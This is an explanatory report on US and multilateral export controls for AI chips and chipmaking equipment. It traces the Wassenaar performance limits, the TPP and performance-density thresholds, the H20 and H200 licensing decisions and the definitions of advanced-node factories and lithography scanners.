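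The related limits were set for different reasons. For software and technology, the basic Wassenaar limit was 0.04 WT, just above the speed of the fastest single chips manufacturers expected to produce by the end of 2007. A stricter list of sensitive items began at 0.1 WT for technology for developing and producing computers, to catch small vector systems such as an eight-processor Cray X1. For shipments to countries the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism, BIS converted its old limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, to 0.00001 WT.

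By then the main limit affected very few sales. BIS expected the new formula to reduce licence applications for fast computers by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over six months.

### The limits from 1992

The table shows the American limits. The figures until 2002 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and those from 1996 to 2002 are the limits for Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia. The later rows give the Wassenaar limit in entry 4.A.3 and the year the United States added it to its own rules.

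| Date | Limit | Who or what it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | All exports |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | General limit |
| 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 MTOPS | Military users / any user |
| February 2000 | 6,500 / 12,300 MTOPS | Military / civilian users |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 MTOPS | Any user |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 MTOPS | Any user |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Any user |
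| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar limit, in the new unit |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar limit |
| 2012 | 3 WT | Wassenaar limit |
| 2014 | 8 WT | Wassenaar limit |
| 2015 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar limit |
| 2018 | 29 WT | Wassenaar limit, after a step at 16 WT |
| By 2023 | 70 WT | Wassenaar limit |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the ten years to 2002, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that products on the market prompted the last of these increases. A single Itanium processor of the time scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, exactly the new limit. The 2006 increase relaxed the control as well as changing the units. Every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below the new limit of 0.75 WT, and so were some faster ones.

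The limit rose from 0.75 to 70 WT over about 17 years, another factor of 93. The new formula gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a better way to rank computers, but the agency still had to raise the limit repeatedly, and each increase took time. The plenary agreed on the first increase in December 2009. According to BIS, the president's report to Congress followed in February 2011, after which the agency could change its rules. BIS also moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1 in 2006, and did the same for Albania and Croatia in the 2011 rule, after they had joined NATO.

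### Why a 64-bit measure misses AI chips

BIS had good reason to count only 64-bit arithmetic. A program that simulates an explosion or the weather uses the results of each step as the input for the next, millions of times, so small rounding errors can build up and spoil the answer. Using 64-bit numbers keeps those errors small. Excluding arithmetic on shorter numbers also removed the inflated scores of desktop chips.

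Neural networks work with much less precise arithmetic. Their outputs depend on a great many multiplications and additions, none of which has to be exact, so developers train and run them with numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer.

Suppose a chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. Its TPP is 16,000, more than three times the American threshold for the fastest AI chips. Its APP is zero, because the Wassenaar Arrangement assigns a rate of zero to any processor that cannot work with numbers of 64 bits or more. A computer with a thousand such chips would also score zero. If the designer added circuits for 2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the chip's APP would rise to only 0.6 WT, or 1.8 WT if it met the definition of a vector processor.

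Under CTP, which gave a 16-bit operation half the weight of a 64-bit one, this chip would score about 500 million MTOPS, more than 2,600 times the 2002 limit. Governments had dropped short operations from the measure because in 2005 they mainly reflected a computer's ability to play video. TPP counts them again, but gives a 16-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one instead of half.

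A second gap is that APP does not measure a whole cluster. An AI data centre consists of many servers that exchange data over fast networks, but under the Wassenaar note the exporter calculates APP separately for each group of processors that shares memory. A rule about the total computing power in a building needs a different unit, such as the aggregate TPP in the American rule of November 2026.

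### Consensus after 2022

The United States began to control AI chips in October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia was still a member of Wassenaar, so new entries on the control list needed its consent. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the list. The European Commission (2025) also cited Russia's behaviour as the reason the export control regimes made few changes in 2024. Wassenaar keeps its deliberations confidential, so these accounts come from one side, and outsiders cannot check which proposals Russia blocked or what reasons it gave.

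Members have kept updating controls on less contentious items. At the December 2025 plenary, they revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights they judged to have no military significance. The statement mentions no new control on AI chips. The next plenary was due in December 2026, the regime's thirtieth year.

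Russia can therefore stop its rivals from adding chips to the common list, but they can still require export licenses for chips under their own laws, because Wassenaar does not limit what a member may control.

### Matching lists outside the regime

Governments that wanted new controls began adding them to their own lists, often in similar terms. *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the United States, the EU, Japan and the UK as moving beyond the regime in this way. Japan listed 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In April 2024 the UK added entries for quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. In September 2024 BIS listed similar items and created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. CFISS describes this as the agency's first step towards recognising ad hoc agreements with like-minded states.

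The EU's common list may contain only items that reflect commitments its member states have accepted under treaties or international regimes, so the EU faced a legal obstacle when a Russian veto prevented a normal Wassenaar commitment. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had themselves accepted commitments on the blocked items, which allowed the Commission to add the items by a delegated act. This is a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months.

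Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* dates the start of these controls to 15 November 2025. The new entries, numbered in a "500" series, were the first on the EU list that no regime had agreed. They included chips with a TPP of at least 6,000 and quantum computers. Member states accepted more commitments in April 2026, and a second group of entries took effect on 20 November 2026. It added more chipmaking equipment and slower data-centre chips, those with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

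The second round took about seven months from commitment to law, while a new Wassenaar entry can take three years. Other countries can copy the result. According to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026), Norway will probably do so because it uses the EU list in its own regulations. The entries also restrict trade with Russia, because EU sanctions prohibit sales there of anything on the dual-use list, with some exceptions.

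EU countries can impose controls beyond the common list. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records these national measures, including a Bulgarian requirement for licences on some unlisted items under conditions that EU law sets.

These lists are similar but not identical, and no plenary reconciles them. The American list requires a licence for a data-centre processor with a TPP of 4,800, whatever its die area. The EU's limit was 6,000 in its first year, so the same processor did not need a licence there. Since 20 November 2026 it has needed one, but only if its density is at least 5.92, which at this TPP means an applicable die area of no more than about 811 square millimetres.

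## Listing chips by speed and density

The 4,800 threshold in the American list dates from October 2022, when BIS created entry 3A090, but little else from that first version remains. BIS rewrote the entry a year later and has added to it since, largely because of the chips companies could still sell to China. Most of the chips in this history are Nvidia's. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips before the controls tightened, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

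### Speed combined with fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on AI hardware. Entry 3A090 covered chips. Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explains that entry 4A090 covered computers, electronic assemblies and components containing those chips. An exporter therefore could not avoid the rule by shipping a chip inside a server.

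The original 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the 600-gigabyte figure as the total in both directions over all inputs and outputs, excluding traffic with volatile memory. The licence requirement applied only to China, and BIS presumed it would refuse nearly all applications.

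The second condition concerned interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Chips in a training cluster constantly swap intermediate results, and slow links leave them waiting much of the time. A test that combined speed with fast links would therefore pick out the chips best suited to large clusters.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either one. Nvidia's A100 moved 600 gigabytes per second over NVLink, the company's own connection between chips, and another 64 over the ordinary connection to the rest of the computer. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which kept the A100's full speed but had an NVLink rate of 400, for a total of 464. The H800 of 2023 was a version of the newer H100 with the NVLink rate cut from 900 to 400. Its ordinary connection was faster,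 at 128, which brought the total to 528. Nvidia could sell both the A800 and the H800 to China without a licence, although the H800 was more than three times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit arithmetic.

In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s in a little under two months, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. It put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and test runs. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took 512 H800s and cost $294,000.

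DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slow links. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication, and they timed data transfers to overlap with calculation. A rough check suggests that this worked. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and used 37 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 in the same time. They achieved about a third of that peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. However, V3 did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.

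All of these figures come from DeepSeek. If they are right, the company had to use engineering time and some of each chip's capacity to work around the limit on interconnect bandwidth, but it still trained a leading model. Nvidia had sold the H800 in China for well under a year when BIS restricted its export, yet DeepSeek was still training on these chips more than a year later.

### Total processing performance and performance density

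In October 2023 BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the entry. It kept the speed threshold, which alone now covered the A800 and H800, and added a test that accounts for a chip's size. The new test was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one (quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023).

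The 2022 text had separate calculations for different kinds of circuit. The new one had a single formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because data sheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains. An A100 can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. The data sheet's figure of 312 trillion operations per second already counts each multiply-accumulate as two.

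The size test uses performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern factories make. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by attaching memory or cheap, older silicon.

A chip's area is a rough stand-in for its cost, because factories process silicon in wafers of a standard size. A chip with more speed per square millimetre therefore usually gives more computing for the money. A buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more, but with low-density chips this takes much more silicon. The density test lets BIS cover small, efficient chips without covering every older chip of the same speed.

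The two tests produce the following bands for chips that makers design or market for data centres:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
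| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Other chips, such as those in gaming cards, come under the entry only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. The entry applies regardless of processor type, and a note names graphics processors, tensor processing units, vision processors and reprogrammable chips, among others.

Paragraph .b was meant for less powerful chips that BIS still wanted to watch. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that require prior notification. The Notified Advanced Computing exception lets a seller notify BIS of a plan to sell such a data-centre chip to China. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence.

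### Five chips against the thresholds

The next table applies the formulas to five Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications for speed and published figures for die area. The V100 dates from 2017, and the L4 is a small chip for running models and processing video. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
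|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Not covered |
| A100, A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100, H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not covered |

The A100 narrowly exceeds both 3A090.a thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 against 4,800 and a density of 6.0 against 5.92. BIS seems to have based the thresholds on it. The H100 far exceeds both thresholds.

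The L4 is the clearest case of a chip listed only because of its density. Its TPP is well below half the main threshold, and it would not have been controlled under the 2022 test. But eight or nine L4s have the combined TPP of an H100, and BIS wanted to prevent buyers from making that substitution. The V100 is slightly faster than the L4 but falls outside the entry because it uses almost three times as much silicon to reach that speed.

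The H20 is below all the thresholds, two of them narrowly. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, short of 2,400, which would have put it under paragraph .b because its density is above 1.6. A density of 3.2, about 9 per cent higher than the H20's, would also have put it in .b because its TPP is over 1,600. Nvidia kept the density low by using the H100's large die with most of its arithmetic capacity unavailable. A new chip with the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and needed a notification or a licence.

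A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more escapes .b only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmaking machines print patterns of at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so such a product would normally have to combine at least two large, slow dies. In practice, a TPP of 2,400 is the upper limit for an unlisted data-centre processor on a single modern die.

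BIS also made it clearer which products containing these chips are controlled. The 2022 rule had extended the controls to any other listed item that met or exceeded the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090, and exporters had to work out which items those were. BIS replaced this wording by adding paragraphs ending in .z to nine other entries. For example, a networking device with strong encryption might belong in entry 5A002 because of the encryption. If it also contains a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, it goes in 5A002.z, and the AI-chip rules apply as well.

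### Why memory bandwidth matters for running a model

TPP and performance density measure how quickly a chip can calculate. When a trained language model writes an answer, the chip often spends most of its time reading from memory, because the model generates one token at a time and the chip has to read all the weights the model uses for each token. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read them.

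A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, so it can read all the weights about 48 times per second and write at most 48 tokens per second for one user. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 57 tokens per second. Each token takes only about two operations per weight, so at that rate the H20 performs 8 trillion of the 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second it is capable of. The H20 is faster than the H100 for this job, although it has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

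The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many people at once. One pass through the weights can produce a token for each of several users, which multiplies the arithmetic but not the reading of weights. By the same figures, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. The chip also has to read stored data about each conversation, so long conversations make memory bandwidth important again. In training, the chip applies each weight it reads to thousands of tokens at once, so calculation is usually the bottleneck. A list based on TPP therefore restrains training more than it restrains the use of trained models.

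In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to the list as paragraph 3A090.c, through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Manufacturers make this memory by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically, so that a small component can deliver data very quickly. The threshold is also a density, set at more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. A stack with an area of 110 square millimetres that delivers 670 gigabytes per second, roughly what each stack in an H100 provides, has a density of about 6.

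Paragraph .c restricts memory that Chinese companies need for their own AI chips. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the rules are meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its domestic chip industry. A Chinese designer could have a processor made in China but would still need memory from abroad, chiefly South Korea. The paragraph does not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor if the product's main function is processing, so it did not affect the H20.

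### The letter about the H20

The US government next restricted the H20 by letter. In an April 2025 filing, Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on 9 April that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence. The requirement also applied to any other Nvidia circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

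The regulations allow BIS to impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. This is quick because BIS does not have to write a general definition or publish a rule. But the notice binds only the company that receives it, and other manufacturers cannot look up the threshold. The text of 3A090.a and .b did not change, so it still had no parameter for memory or interconnect bandwidth.

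Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government reversed course in the summer. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) notes that the government cleared the H20 for China about half a year before the H200. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that large orders had not come in.

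### Case-by-case review for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. That is almost seven times the TPP and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of the H20. The January 2026 rule put the decision into effect with its limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

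The rule also lists AMD's MI325X as eligible. Its TPP is 20,919, according to National Law Review, which is 0.4 per cent below the limit. AMD gives its memory bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS probably chose the limits to include this chip, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit limits that already existed. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, has a TPP of 36,000 and remained under a presumption of denial.

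The rule counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package. All traffic between the processor and its working memory must be counted as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer cannot exclude some of it by moving memory onto a separate board. The rule sets no separate limit on interconnect bandwidth, but applicants must report it, along with memory capacity and peak power use. They must also explain any change in the product's specifications since its launch.

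Meeting the two limits is only the start of an application. The exporter must also satisfy conditions on supply, security and testing.

The supply conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US customers' orders for any of its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for the United States. This could be hard to satisfy in a shortage, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes. The 50 per cent cap on shipments to China is cumulative. The total computing power of the exported chips cannot exceed half that of all the chips of the same product that the maker has shipped to US customers since it went on sale. If US customers stop buying an older chip, the cap on its exports to China stops rising.

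The exporter must describe how the buyer will guard the chips and screen its own customers. No military user may have the chips or access them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS wants a list of intended remote users that are in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or have parent companies based there.

Such a buyer must also agree not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS approves. Read literally, this would require Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes many of its models, to get American permission before releasing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS would struggle to enforce this condition, since nobody can tell from a file of weights which chips produced it.

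The laboratory must test the chip in the United States. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity against the application, and the exporter must send BIS the result before shipping. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that rely on it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

The rule contains nothing about the US government receiving 25 per cent of the revenue, though news reports often list this as a further condition. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the payment takes the form of a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. The chips already have to take this route because of the testing requirement.

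None of this changed entry 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the parts of the regulations on licensing policy, end uses and applications, but not the part that contains the list. The H200 therefore still needs a licence, and BIS could go back to refusing every application without changing a threshold. The rule of November 2026 rearranged the destinations and added controls on data centres and foundries, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions no change to the TPP or density figures, which date from 2023.

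### Reasons for the policy and objections to it

BIS presented the January rule as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the agency, argued that export controls should change as technology does and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long said that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors.

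Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the reported reasoning inside the government. Chinese companies had worked harder on their own processors since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C had become good enough for many uses. Officials apparently concluded that H200 sales could slow this effort, while the United States kept its lead by withholding Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

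Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress called the change a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips at the time, but it can train modern models, and a buyer can partly make up for older chips by using more of them. Sales on that scale would also give Chinese developers computing power immediately, while any effect on Huawei's progress would take years to appear.

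The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese companies would buy American chips in place of domestic ones or in addition to them. If they bought the H200 in place of Huawei's chips, Huawei would lose revenue and experience, as the American government hoped. If they bought both, China would have more computing power and its chip industry would keep its customers. Beijing seems to have aimed for the second outcome. Chinese officials considered requiring companies to buy a certain proportion of domestic chips alongside Nvidia's, and told some companies to expect approval for the H200 only in special circumstances, such as university research. This weakens the argument that sales would make China dependent on American technology, because Beijing can limit that dependence whenever it likes.

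### Licences and sales up to November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing data. From December 2025 to May 2026, Nvidia, AMD and their distributors applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of about 950,000 chips, while Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD got everything they asked for.

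Reuters' sources had put the maximum at 75,000 chips per customer, but the committee's data show that some corporate groups could get twice as many by using both suppliers. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and a similar number of AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had a similar arrangement. At their theoretical peak, Tencent's 150,000 chips would take about a week to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the former control on model weights.

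Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military companies. He doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The companies are Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which were approved for 272,000 chips in total. Only Tencent, with 17 per cent of all approved chips, was formally on the Pentagon's list when BIS made its decisions. The Pentagon had added the other three in February 2026, but it withdrew that list soon afterwards and named them again in June. The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which includes significant security requirements.

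Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. In mid-May about ten Chinese companies had clearance, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to them, partly because Beijing had advised them to hold back. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 Nvidia had revenue of $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Eastland and Ford attribute all of this to the H200, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes it as revenue from licensed products of the Hopper generation, which also includes the H20.

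Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for that many chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. If there were that many chips in Hong Kong, that quarter's revenue must have excluded most of them.

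On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, and BIS had not withdrawn the policy. Nvidia has not said whether it will resume shipments.

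## Defining advanced chipmaking by technology node

A country that cannot buy fast AI chips can try to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as a reason for restricting China's chip factories as well as its chip purchases. TPP and performance density are of little use here, because a company that sells an etching machine cannot know the speed of every chip the machine will work on. BIS instead describes a factory by the generation of chips it makes, and a machine by what it can do to a wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories build chips.

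### What "14 nanometres" refers to

Chipmakers call a manufacturing generation a technology node and label it with a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Until the 1990s the label roughly matched a physical dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. Later the parts of a transistor stopped shrinking at the same rate. Companies still cut the label by about 30 per cent each generation, because a square with sides 30 per cent shorter has about half the area.

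The table gives published dimensions for three mid-2010s processes. Each spacing is the distance from the centre of one feature to the centre of the next.

| Process | Gate spacing (nm) | Tightest wire spacing (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel "14 nm" | 70 | 52 |
| Samsung "14 nm" | 78 | 64 |
| TSMC "16 nm" | 90 | 64 |

None of these lengths is 14 or 16 nanometres, and the two processes called 14 nm differ from each other. TSMC's 16 nm process has the same wire spacing as its earlier 20 nm process. The main change was the switch from planar transistors to non-planar ones called FinFETs. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel under the gate. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, so less current leaks when the transistor is off.

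BIS writes "16/14 nanometres" because companies used two labels for the same generation of technology. For foundries, its rules refer to a table in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry planning document that assigns a range of labels to each generation.

### Tests for logic, flash and DRAM

The tests for advanced factories date from October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined "advanced-node integrated circuit", with separate tests for logic chips, including processors, and for each of the two main kinds of memory.

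| Type of chip | What makes it advanced-node |
|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND flash, which keeps data without power | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory, until December 2024 | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| DRAM, rule of December 2024 | Cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |
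| DRAM, as revised in January 2025 | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Exporters need a licence to send almost any item subject to the American rules to a building in China if they know a company makes such chips there. This includes EAR99 goods, which they could otherwise ship freely.

A logic process counts as advanced if it uses non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, or if its node is 16/14 nm or less. Intel's 22 nm process has used FinFETs since 2011, so it qualifies even though its node is above that threshold.

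Flash makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so a layer count tracks their progress better than a length would.

DRAM was harder to define because a DRAM cell has several sets of lines with different spacings, and half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. DRAM makers also label their generations loosely, with terms such as "1x" and "1y". In the usual DRAM layout, a cell's area is six times the square of the half-pitch. At the old limit of 18 nanometres, that is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres, so the December 2024 rule seems to have converted the old limit into an area.

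The conversion mattered for a chip from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. In January 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, reported on a CXMT chip that stored 16 gigabits on 67 square millimetres, or 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre. TechInsights described the process as 16 nm, which would put the chip inside the old limit. But it measured the cell at about 0.0020 square micrometres, which implies a half-pitch of 18.3 nm, just outside that limit. The chip also fell just outside both December limits, on cell area and density. The January limits cover it on either measure.

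Through-silicon vias are vertical connections that pass through a memory die to the one above or below. High-bandwidth memory needs thousands of them, so the third DRAM test covers memory dies made for AI processors even if their cells are large.

### What a finished chip reveals

A laboratory with an electron microscope can check most of this definition on a purchased chip. A cross-section shows whether the transistors have fins and how many layers a flash chip has. Dividing a memory chip's capacity by its area gives its density. The node label is the exception, because the laboratory has to compare the spacings it measures with those of known processes to decide which generation the chip belongs to.

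The exporter of an etching machine, by contrast, needs to know what a particular factory makes or will make. It cannot tell from a finished chip which factory made it, how many such chips that factory produces, or the factory's yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work.

Equipment suppliers can see some of what happens inside a factory. When a commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to military manufacturers, BIS replied that equipment exporters typically have staff on site to help run the machines. Exporters still asked the government to name the factories. In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that have their own licence requirements. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, many had been involved in making advanced-node chips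 or the equipment for them. BIS also published eight new warning signs for exporters, because the government cannot list a factory it has not found.

### Listing machines by what they can do

Equipment entries describe physical results instead of naming a node. This makes them precise, but a result that sounds advanced may have been achievable for decades. In October 2022 BIS listed machines that could fill tiny holes in a chip with cobalt or tungsten, leaving no gap in the metal larger than 3 nanometres. A commenter replied that factories had used such tungsten machines for more than twenty years to make chips of the 90 nm generation and larger. BIS rewrote the entry to specify the type of tungsten process and to cover machines designed for the result, rather than machines "capable of" it.

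The same list was too narrow elsewhere. One entry covered machines that use an electric current to plate wafers with cobalt. BIS added electroless plating, a chemical method that uses no current, after another commenter pointed out that it could do a similar job.

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule. Many commenters accepted its aims but argued that foreign manufacturers would redesign their machines without American parts to avoid it. The agency answered that its licensing decisions would consider how easily a buyer could replace an item. It also moved the entries into older parts of the list, 3B001 and 3B002, to make compliance easier for companies worldwide.

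Lithography gives the clearest case of an entry based on physics. A lithography scanner shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Entry 3B001 covers any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. This includes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines of ASML, a Dutch company and their only commercial maker. For longer wavelengths, the exporter calculates a minimum resolvable feature size:

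Minimum feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. K is a process factor for everything else that affects sharpness, such as the coating and the angle of the light. A lower K gives finer detail from the same lens, but K cannot go below 0.25 for regular lines printed in one exposure.

An immersion scanner has a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The Wassenaar list and the older American entry both set K at 0.35. With that value and a wavelength of 193 nanometres, an immersion scanner's minimum resolvable feature size is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres. The entry covered machines with a feature size of 45 nanometres or less, so exporters could ship these scanners to China. To reach 45, a scanner would have needed a numerical aperture of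 1.50, which is impossible with water because its refractive index at this wavelength is about 1.44.

In October 2023 BIS set K at 0.25 and left the limit at 45 nanometres. The result for the same scanner became 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or 35.7 nanometres, which met the resolution test. Dry scanners, which use the same light without water, still did not meet it.

| Scanner | Numerical aperture | Result with K = 0.35 (nm) | Result with K = 0.25 (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Entry 3B001 since October 2023 |
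|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 193 nm light | 0.93 | 72.6 | 51.9 | Not relevant | Not covered |
| ASML NXT:1980Di, immersion | 1.35 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 1.6 | Covered |
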